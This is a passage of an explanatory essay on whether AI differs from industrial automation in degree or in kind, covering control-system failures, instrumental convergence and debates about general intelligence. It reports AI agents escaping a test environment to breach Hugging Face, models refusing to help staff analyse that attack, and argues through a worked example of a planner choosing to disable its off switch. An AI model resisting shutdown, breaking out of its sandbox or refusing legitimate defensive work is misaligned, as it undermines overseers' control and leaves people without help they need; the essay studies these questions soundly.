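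They argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT at once, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it in making clinical decisions. Their explanation is that a language model is general and fits into existing work much as a human assistant does, so nobody has to reorganize the workplace first.

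Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two sides are partly counting different things, and both sets of numbers are now old.

Alexander and his co-authors agree that AI progress is continuous but deny that this is reassuring. Their model of it has no sudden jumps, and they point out that exponential curves are continuous too. They compare this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away. I think this is their best point, because it separates "gradual" from "slow", which tend to be confused in the economic history. They also expect the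 fastest growth inside the AI companies, where employees adopt new models immediately and few regulations apply.

The two sides also disagree about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence isn't a single scale, and that AI isn't usefully more intelligent than people who use AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both. Alexander and his co-authors reply that size isn't a single scale either, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. They see no reason for the limit to be the best human performance so far, since new record-holders and better tools keep improving on that performance.

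Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this misreads them, since they never tied human ability to biology. On their view, if AI makes forecasters better, human ability has improved. But this counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in human ability as long as a person is on the team, even though that person may at some point add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in chess, where a player paired with a computer can hardly do better than to play its moves. Their argument depends on most other work being unlike chess.

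### The argument in 2026

*Data-centre slowdown* (2026), an opinion column in Mint, contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts claiming to settle 377 open questions in mathematics with the columnist's bank, which still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. The normal-technology view predicts this combination of fast invention and slow diffusion. But if most of the proofs hold up, research mathematics joins chess among the things AI does extraordinarily well, and there seem to be more of these than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They could answer that proofs, like chess games, are unusually easy to check without running experiments in the world.

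Narayanan still holds his view, but he now says more about what could make it wrong. The 2025 essay said little about AI systems that improve AI systems. According to a footnote to the guide later that year, the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement were achieved. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he gave self-improvement as his example. He added that he wasn't worried about it.

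In September Narayanan commented on a chart from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing how much of its research AI had automated. He argued that automating tasks is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already had AI writing nearly all their code, he said, but they were delivering only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it lets people oversee the process. He thinks people could lose control if AI systems built their successors in a fully closed loop, with no people involved, and he suggests that governments regulate it.

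This is a notable concession for the degree view. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor still summarize their argument, from an earlier essay, that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. The closed loop is not quite a capability threshold, since companies would have to choose to remove the people, but Narayanan thinks that more automation might bring a different sort of change at that point.

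July's security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is harder to count as evidence for either side. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that organisations try systems out in less important settings first, and so catch a badly behaved one before it can do much damage, but in this case the damage happened during the test.

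Other details of the breach support the 2025 essay. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect the intrusion. When staff asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work. The essay had warned that such restrictions could leave defenders without the tools they need.

### Why "only a difference of degree" does not mean "safe"

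*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that the argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs, and the case it makes for safety doesn't rest on that argument. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen society's defences, which they think would work better than restricting the technology. A reader can accept their account of electricity and factories and still disagree with them about which policy would work better.

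They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Until those measurements came in, 2% was still the right number to plan with.

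The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in 2026, likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI is unlike anything before it. That seems fair for the claim that AI is unprecedented, but less fair for the claim that it is dangerous. Plenty of ordinary technology is dangerous, and engineers normally have to show that a chemical plant is safe before anyone runs it.

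The same mistake can do more damage when a control system can act in more ways. If a PID controller's temperature sensor falls out of a 60 °C vat and hangs in cool air, the reading stays low, the accumulated error climbs, and the controller drives the heater to full power. The controller follows its formula exactly and ruins one vat. If a system that could also buy fuel, reschedule the plant and override the operators' settings received the same mistaken measurement, the losses could be far larger.

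## The case that superintelligence would differ in kind

People who think a superintelligence would differ in kind agree that a mistaken measurement would do more damage in a more powerful system, but they worry more about what would happen when somebody tried to correct the mistake. A superintelligence might try to keep an engineer away from a misplaced sensor, which a PID controller does not do.

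### The argument and its defenders

The best-known form of the argument is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine that becomes more intelligent won't necessarily come to share human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same few means, such as survival and resources. Even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could use more hardware, and people might get in its way. Bostrom suggested that the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. He hedged this more than his readers tend to remember. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom said only that the outlines of such an argument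 were visible.

Russell reaches a similar conclusion from his objection to fixed objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the medical literature within hours. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs.

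Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case with the fewest qualifications. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. Evolution rewarded human ancestors for finding energy-rich food, but their descendants now buy sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce similarly unintended goals. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, without malice, by using the world's resources for other purposes.

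The argument for a difference in kind comes to four steps:

1. A controller acts only on variables that its designer chose.
2. A superintelligent planner could act on anything it can model, including its operators.
3. For most goals, the planner would do better if it kept running and gained resources.
4. If its goal were mistaken, it would therefore resist people who tried to correct it, whereas a faulty controller merely fails.

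Resistance is supposed to appear once a system plans well enough and knows enough about its situation, without any mysterious ingredient. In Adler's terms, the difference in kind would then be "superficial", because a threshold in those abilities would explain it.

### A controller that failed without planning anything

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir and lets it run back down through turbines when people need electricity. On 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall and washed away the bank of loose rock beneath it, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. According to the National Weather Service, more than a billion gallons rushed down the mountain and carried a state park superintendent and his family, along with their home, at least a quarter of a mile. All five were injured. The station's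 owner, Ameren, later agreed to compensate the state with $180 million in cash and property (St. Louis Public Radio, 2008).

A programmable logic controller (PLC) ran the pumps at the Taum Sauk reservoir. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), engineers who investigated for the federal regulator, found that it had worked from false readings. Its pressure sensors hung in plastic pipes that the installers had not anchored to the reservoir's face, because bolts would have pierced a new waterproof liner. Currents from the pumps bent the pipes and lifted the sensors closer to the surface, so their readings were too low. The night before the collapse, the reading did not change for twelve minutes while the water rose about two feet.

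By morning the sensors read about four feet too low. The PLC was set to stop the last pump at a reading of 1,594 feet. An operator stopped it by hand at a reading of 1,593.7 feet, but the real level had already passed the lowest part of the wall, at 1,597 feet.

The station also had two backup probes near the top of the wall, which would stop the pumps if water touched both for a minute. The upper probe was higher than 33 of the wall's panels, so water could spill over the wall without reaching it. Hendron and colleagues received no documents or interview answers explaining when or why anyone had raised the probes so high. According to a police report described in St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), employees had raised them so the reservoir could hold more water and generate more electricity.

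The accident fits the first step well. The PLC's program dealt with water levels and pumps, and had no variable for the wall's condition or the family below. The accident also fits the last step's description of a faulty controller. In September, after staff saw water within four inches of the top of the wall, they dropped one sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In October they noticed that the pipes had moved, and lowered the shutdown levels by two feet. Both corrections were too small, but the PLC ran with the new settings as soon as staff entered them.

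If the police report is right, people raised the probes to defeat the backup because it limited what the station could earn. Bostrom worries that a sufficiently capable machine would have its own reason to do the same. But a system can cause serious harm without any such reason, as this accident shows, since an ordinary controller with bad sensors emptied a reservoir onto a house.

### From modelling people to having power over them

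The second step conflates the ability to predict operators' behaviour with the ability to affect it. A planner whose only output is the setting of one valve can do very little to influence its operators, even with a perfect model of the control room. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, and it is a reasonable objection to the step as it stands.

Defenders reply that any output people read gives a system a way to affect them, and that a system's access tends to grow. A superintelligence might persuade someone to give it more access, or find a flaw in the software that confines it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did on a small scale. How far this would go depends on what people connect to the system and how good their security is, neither of which can be inferred from a definition of superintelligence.

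Defenders of this view cite the difference between humans and other apes as evidence that better thinking brings power. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cells. The two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Yet there are more than eight billion people, while comparatively few other great apes survive in the wild, and their future depends on what people do with forests. People can endanger gorillas without hating them, simply by using their land. Bostrom opens his book with this comparison, and Russell calls it the gorilla problem.

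The comparison shows that a modest biological difference can go with a vast difference in power. It is less clear evidence of a threshold, because people have had brains like ours for about 300,000 years and lived in small groups with stone tools for most of that time. Much of the power came later, from knowledge that people passed on and added to.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose each generation invents 10 useful techniques and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The total then settles where losses match inventions:

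total = 10 / (1 − r)

If each generation adds 10 techniques and half of all knowledge survives to the next, the total settles at 20 techniques. With 90% survival it settles at 100, and with 99% at 1,000. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. The first three cases differ only in degree, although the third has fifty times the knowledge of the first. Only the fourth is a true threshold. Because the species between apes and humans are extinct, we have only two points on this scale and can't tell which kind of curve joins them.

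The comparison between apes and humans has a further gap. Even if humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, AI systems already learn from that knowledge, so crossing the same threshold would bring them level with people and not necessarily past them. Bostrom answers that software has advantages of its own. It can run faster than a brain, and one copy can pass what it has learned to all the others exactly. Those advantages may well be enough for a vast difference in power, but this argument rests on the properties of software, and the comparison with apes no longer adds much support.

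The comparison with apes also doesn't show that a superintelligence would have similar motives to ours. People took over the gorillas' land because they wanted it, and evolution had shaped them to want such things. A superintelligence would need some other source for such wants, and the third step is meant to identify one.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged, unless their designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom's similar list adds better technology. Russell summed up the point about survival as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes.

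The method that decided when to repair a pump also shows how this works. Suppose a planner earns 1 for each hour that it pumps water, with γ = 0.9, so that pumping for ever is worth 10. Its operators have a 20% chance of switching it off after each hour, and from then on it earns nothing. Its value V is therefore

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V

which gives about 3.6. Now suppose it can disable the switch at a one-off cost of 2. That leaves it with 10 − 2 = 8, so the best plan is to disable the switch. Nobody gave this planner a goal of survival. It "wants" to stay on only because being on is a means to pumping. If its model of the plant leaves out the operators, it expects 10 whether or not it disables the switch, and has no reason to pay 2 for nothing. Everything else about the two planners is the same.

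In this example, the conclusion depends on the penalty for disabling the switch. If that penalty were more than about 6.4, the planner would leave the switch alone. The penalty might be high because the switch is hard to reach, or because the designers set a high one for touching it. Defenders of the argument doubt that designers could think of every way around the switch and put a penalty on each.

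A few examples can't establish what holds for most goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove general results, which his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops. They take all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes and count how many favour each action. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which is one outcome, or enter a room and settle into either of two states there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Being off gets the top reward in two of them, and in the other four a machine that gives enough weight to later rewards does better to enter the room. If the room has nine states, being off is best in only one assignment in ten, because it is a single outcome and staying on keeps nine others available.

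### Objections to instrumental convergence

The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad both begin with a gap in Bostrom's definition, which moves from the claim that certain means would help with most goals to the claim that most agents will pursue those means. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first would slow it down.

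Gallow then asks what follows if a superintelligence's desires are random. He proves that, for any two actions in a one-off choice, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more actions, it is mildly biased towards those that leave less to chance. The expected value of an action with an uncertain result averages over liked and disliked outcomes, so it tends to fall in the middle. An action with a certain result is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. In one simple version of the model, Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. A certain outcome scores 1, two equally likely outcomes score about 0.71, and four score 0.5. In his illustration with three actions, the machine's chances of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%, which is far from making catastrophe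 the default outcome.

He finds two more biases, one towards keeping one's desires and one towards actions that leave more choices for later. He finds no bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement as such. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, since a machine can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself will choose.

One reply is that one-off choices leave out the point of instrumental convergence, which is to get into a better position for later. Gallow also considers longer series of choices, and that is where he finds a bias towards keeping options open. But such plans are also less predictable, which counts against them. When a reader asked him online about a particular case, Gallow answered that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

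A more serious weakness is that Gallow's model assigns goals at random, so the value the machine places on one possible world is no guide to the value it places on any other. Hardly any goal that people would give a machine is like that. A machine built to supply as much clean water as possible would rank three tonnes above two and two above one, and more pumps would help it in nearly every situation. Gallow's result counts against inferring danger only from our ignorance of a machine's goals, but it applies much less to ordinary open-ended goals like this one.

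Thorstad finds a different problem with Turner's theorem. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a large set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The machine can move among these states, perhaps counting sheep, but can never leave them. If Dreamland has 20 states and the room has nine, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 20 of every 29 assignments. Either most machines would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or a sensible machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which undermines the original reason for expecting machines to avoid being off.

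Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he puts on these outcomes were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most rearrangements would favour a crime. These possibilities do not make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and were not picked at random.

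Training doesn't pick goals at random either, but several different goals may fit the rewards that a system received. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, of Google DeepMind, proved in 2023 that under some simplifying assumptions, a system with one of those goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection, although the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

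Critics of Bostrom's list have disputed goal preservation as well as survival and resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it still has. This contradicts Gallow, who had accepted goal preservation but few other items on the list. A commenter replies that people may well build systems that care now about whether their present goals succeed later.

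Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position that matters more for the question of kind or degree. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in general, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. So the third step would be weakest for current systems and strongest for a superintelligence, as we would expect if there were a threshold, or at least a difference that grows very steeply.

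### How much power, and how much resistance

Even a machine that values survival and resources might seek them only in moderation. Thorstad separates the claim that intelligent agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Other values limit ambition, as does the fear of failure. The fourth step has the same gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that inferring catastrophic resistance to shutdown from the usefulness of survival requires substantial extra assumptions.

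The missing assumption is usually that the machine's goals would be badly wrong. Thorstad grants that simple systems learn odd goals. For example, one system trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects such errors to shrink as systems learn from a wider range of material. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, whether it would give everyone tumours, as in Russell's cancer example, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

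This shows that Russell's example is dated in one respect, because a system that learned from human writing will know that people who ask for a cure don't want tumours. Yudkowsky and Soares never doubted that a superintelligence would know this. They ask whether it would act on that knowledge, and a polite answer in a conversation is weak evidence that it would. Fixing the problem through training isn't straightforward either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers penalise every attempt to gain power that they notice, they may reward attempts that go undetected.

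Neither side has shown how likely a badly wrong goal is. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests a language model for this kind of reasoning, says that the philosophical critiques leave the safety concern in place but "change the empirical burden". Defenders of the concern now need evidence about the goals that real training produces, which proofs about random goals won't provide.

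### Drexler's services

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals. Bostrom's definition doesn't require that, since it mentions only performance. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed an alternative without that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He complains that writers on the subject had imagined a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes to start instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform.

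Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argues that research and development is a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it. The resulting technology improves AI further, and eventually there is a service for practically any task, including developing new services. That last ability fills the role that other writers assign to a general intelligence. Shah (2019), summarising the model under the same title as Drexler's report, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of bounded tasks.

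A factory that needed a new pump controller could send its requirements to a design service and get back a ladder-logic program. A second service would try to prove the program correct, and a third would look for ways to break it. An engineer would read the results and decide whether to install the program. Together, the services might be far better at control engineering than any person, but none of them would need a stake in what happened to the factory next year. Like Gallow's milk-fetching machine, each would have a small job that resources and survival do little to help.

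Drexler allows that people could build agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in Pablo 2022, an online encyclopedia entry). Agents would be an optional product, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

That leaves the difference in kind optional, because the four steps don't all apply to both designs.

| Part of the argument | Many bounded services | One agent with a lasting goal |
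|---|---|---|
| It can model far more than its designers chose, including people | Yes | Yes |
| It gives great power to somebody | Yes, to whoever runs the services | Yes, to its owners or to the agent itself |
| It gains from staying on and acquiring resources | Hardly, because each task soon ends | Yes for many goals, if the gain exceeds the cost |
| It resists correction | No reason to, and a bad answer is a fault like a misplaced sensor | Yes, if its goal is wrong and resistance pays |

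The strongest objection to Drexler is that agents are commercially attractive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, includes as a separate premise that people will have strong incentives to build capable agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. AI companies now sell agents alongside simpler services, so there is demand for them. But a maintenance agent that finishes once it has found out why a pump stopped is still close to what Drexler describes, unlike an agent ordered to maximise a company's profits indefinitely.

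In 2014, Bostrom raised a subtler problem with machines that only answer questions or carry out instructions. A powerful enough search for solutions might return a plan that meets the stated requirements in a way nobody intended, and the plan might involve building an agent or deceiving someone. In the pump example, the design service could produce a program that passes every test but fails in the plant, even if the service has no wishes of its own. The main protection is then the engineer who reads the results, and that protection weakens if the designs become too complicated to follow or the factory's managers decide that reading them takes too long.

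## The case that present AI is still automation and general intelligence would be something else

The third answer is that a general intelligence would differ in kind from a PLC, but today's AI systems do not. People who hold this view would call it automation if a factory ordered its pump program from an AI design service, however good the program was. They also doubt that better automation brings anyone closer to general intelligence.

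### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued against treating every improvement in a program, however trivial, as progress along a single line that ends in real AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon (cited in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

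A monkey at the top of a 100-metre tree is nearer the moon by about one part in four million, but it can climb no higher, and a taller tree would take it only a little further.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon persuades people because they already know that no tree is tall enough. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, less than a monkey can climb, but rockets took people to the moon 43 years later. Judging by height in 1926 would have favoured the wrong method. Dreyfus was right that early success proves little, but this doesn't show that any particular method will fail. Critics of language models need a further reason to think that these models won't lead to general intelligence.

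Their usual reason is that present AI lacks common sense. Dreyfus thought that researchers who tried to write down the rules behind human thought were bound to fail, and he doubted that AI was possible. He was largely right about hand-written rules. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, which applied rules supplied by human experts and often failed in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell explains that the experts relied on knowledge they weren't aware of having, so they never wrote it down. The rung that fills a tank has the same gap, because nobody wrote a rule for what to do if a worker has climbed inside.

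Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists four fallacies about AI, and the first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. The others help explain why people believe this. People expect the tasks they find hard to be hard for machines too, but chess has been easier to automate than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. They also describe programs in human terms. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that it is "reading", and then assume that it does much of what a human reader does. It may instead rely on a shortcut, as the sepsis predictor relied on doctors' prescriptions.

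She expected AI's cycle of optimistic "springs" and underfunded "winters" to continue, but no winter has come so far. She left open whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. She also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected, and ChatGPT appeared late the following year. This suggests that sceptics are no better than enthusiasts at guessing which problems will stay hard, though it doesn't refute her argument about the continuum.

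### What LeCun thinks is missing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. He believes machines can reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the models are getting really good at writing code, but that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He sounded less absolute in June when, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way".

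LeCun's reason is that text is much easier to predict than the physical world. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of his October talk in Seoul, says he accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences. But he points out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a "level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the related argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

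LeCun says that AI systems need to anticipate the results of their actions, plan, reason, and remember what has happened to them. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build "world models" for this purpose. If such a system controlled the filling of a tank from a camera image, it would work roughly like this:

1. It reduces the image to a short summary, which might cover the water level and the position of the valve.
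2. For each action it could take, it predicts what the summary will be a little later.
3. It takes the action whose predicted result comes closest to the goal, then looks again.

Predicting the summary is much easier than predicting the whole image. Nobody can foresee every ripple on the water, and the ripples don't matter.

Refineries do much the same with model predictive control, and AMI names industrial process control among its intended applications. So some controllers already have, for one process each, an ability that LeCun thinks language models need. Engineers usually supply much of the physics in these controllers, whereas a general world model would have to learn it and cover places and objects that its designers never considered. The gap LeCun describes therefore looks more like a difference in how much a system can learn to predict than like a missing ability that separates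 all automation from intelligence.

LeCun doesn't accept "general intelligence" as the goal either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, questions whether humans are truly general and proposes aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. Such a system would differ from present AI in how well it learns, and it might start out knowing little.

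His comments on this year's accidents fit the automation view better. When Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, he replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the people who had designed leaky test environments. An engineer could say much the same about the Taum Sauk reservoir, where the PLC followed its program and people had installed the sensors badly. But those pumps kept running because of a rule somebody had written, and there was no such rule for breaking into Hugging Face. Even if LeCun is right about who was to blame, he may be describing something that no PLC does.

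### "Automation is not a mind"

Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025) goes further than LeCun. Erik Larson, a fellow of the Discovery Institute with a doctorate in philosophy, wrote it, and most of the text is his essay from 2016. He argued then that a chess program only plays chess and a self-driving car only drives, and that a machine with motives and an inner life would be an enormous leap from there. In his view, futurists such as Ray Kurzweil explain this leap with a story in which narrow AI keeps improving until it crosses a threshold and starts to improve itself. Larson concludes that what people call AI is only automation, not a mind.

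By 2025 Larson's examples needed some revision, because a single language model could discuss chess, translate a contract and write software. He kept his conclusion but added a third category between narrow and general AI for systems that can converse on a broad range of topics. He calls it "Wide AI", a term he takes from other writers. He doesn't explain how wide a system would have to be before it stopped being automation.

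His argument is also about minds, but a machine with no inner life could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. Whether people could control it would depend on what it did.

### Narrowness as dependence on people

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph that reports no experiments, tries to replace such labels with something people can count. It defines narrowness by who does the adapting. A system is narrow in some setting if a person has to change it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for different behaviour, regardless of how many tasks it can do. A language model that can write poetry and debug software is still narrow if somebody must rewrite its instructions or retrain it for each new use. Kriuk therefore counts foundation models, the large trained models that companies adapt to many purposes, as "(mostly) narrow".

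He also says that narrowness has degrees, since a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. He measures the opposite quality, adaptivity, like this:

adaptivity = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a new task, and h_max is the number for a system tuned by hand for that task alone. The last term, ρ, is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. The result is meant to lie between 0 and 1.

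An ordinary PLC scores 0 even if every program runs perfectly, because engineers write a new program for each machine and h therefore equals h_max. Suppose a hand-built program for diagnosing pump faults needs 40 choices, such as alarm thresholds and fault codes. An AI agent might need only 8, including its instructions, its permissions and a limit on its steps. If it finds 90% as many faults as the hand-built program, its adaptivity score is (1 − 8/40) × 0.9 = 0.72. If it finds only half as many, its score is 0.4.

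The definition leads to a similar conclusion without the invented numbers. The agent is still partly narrow, but less so than the PLC. If the alarm log changes its format, a good agent can look at a few lines and adjust its next search, while an engineer has to adjust a PLC that is given a new type of level sensor. But if the company changes its policy on who may order spare parts, somebody has to update the agent's instructions.

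However, the measure doesn't put all controllers at the bottom. A PID controller that retunes its own constants as a heater ages adapts itself to that change, but a language model with fixed parameters doesn't adapt itself if an engineer has to prompt it again whenever the plant changes. Kriuk would accept this, since he says a system is adaptive only with respect to some range of tasks.

A harder problem is deciding whose choices to count. In one passage Kriuk does not count settings that stay the same for every task, but in another he counts a developer's default values as human decisions. The agent's manager made 8 choices, but the developers of its language model made hundreds. If all of those were included, the agent could turn out to depend on people more than the PLC does.

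Even if people agreed on a way of counting, the result would be a difference in degree between a PLC and an AI agent. Kriuk places the difference in kind between a fully adaptive system and general intelligence, which he says needs three capacities that such a system would still lack: forming abstractions that its designers didn't supply, checking its model of the world against reality, and setting its own goals. He calls this difference qualitative, but his formula measures none of the three capacities. He also calls adaptivity the road to general intelligence, which invites Dreyfus's objection. Engineers might remove one setting after another and still be no closer to general intelligence.

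### What would count against it

If people call every new system automation no matter what it does, no result can prove them wrong. So it matters whether they have said what would change their minds, and whether they have kept to that standard.

Dreyfus made one argument of this kind that turned out to be wrong. He argued that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and Papert (1968) made fun of him for it in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Robots have since beaten amateur players, but Dreyfus's argument about common sense didn't depend on this claim about speed.

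Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", holds that building a general intelligence is a qualitatively different task from building a narrow one. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to get complex language processing out of systems that start without explicit symbols, such as neural networks. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, admits that language models have made this untrue. He still counts them as narrow AI, but he prefers the term "closed-scope" because their abilities are very broad yet limited to the sorts of task that people had already put on the internet.

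That suggests testing whether a model can do something that nobody knew how to do when it was trained. OpenAI's recent proofs answering open mathematical questions may meet that standard, if they hold up. Goertzel could reply that proving theorems is an old task and each proof is just another example of it. The test won't settle much until someone defines in advance what counts as a new task.

LeCun's examples of robots and self-driving cars are more definite, but he could still avoid conceding in two ways. If a company trained a car on billions of miles of driving and it could then go anywhere, it would match a teenager's driving but not the few hours of practice the teenager needed. LeCun's comparison doesn't make clear which of these matters. He could also dispute what sort of system had succeeded. Developers already train language models on images and by trial and error. If one of these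 learned to predict the physical world, LeCun could call it a world model, while his opponents could count it as a success for language models.

The opponents have also changed their targets, usually by changing a date. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell notes that when car makers missed their 2020 target, some people tried to redefine "full self-driving". The standard for calling a system "general" has also dropped, since Google DeepMind's scale has an "emerging" level of AGI that the ChatGPT of 2023 already met.

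A missed date means that somebody misjudged the speed of progress, but Larson and Goertzel changed their vocabulary because language models could do far more than the word "narrow" suggested. That retreat counts against grouping today's AI with the PLC, but much less against the claim that something is still missing. The slow learning of robots and self-driving cars remains good evidence for that claim. A robot that learned an unfamiliar physical job in a few hours, with no one adjusting it, would weaken the claim more than another success with text would.

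## Rules written by people and behaviour learned from data

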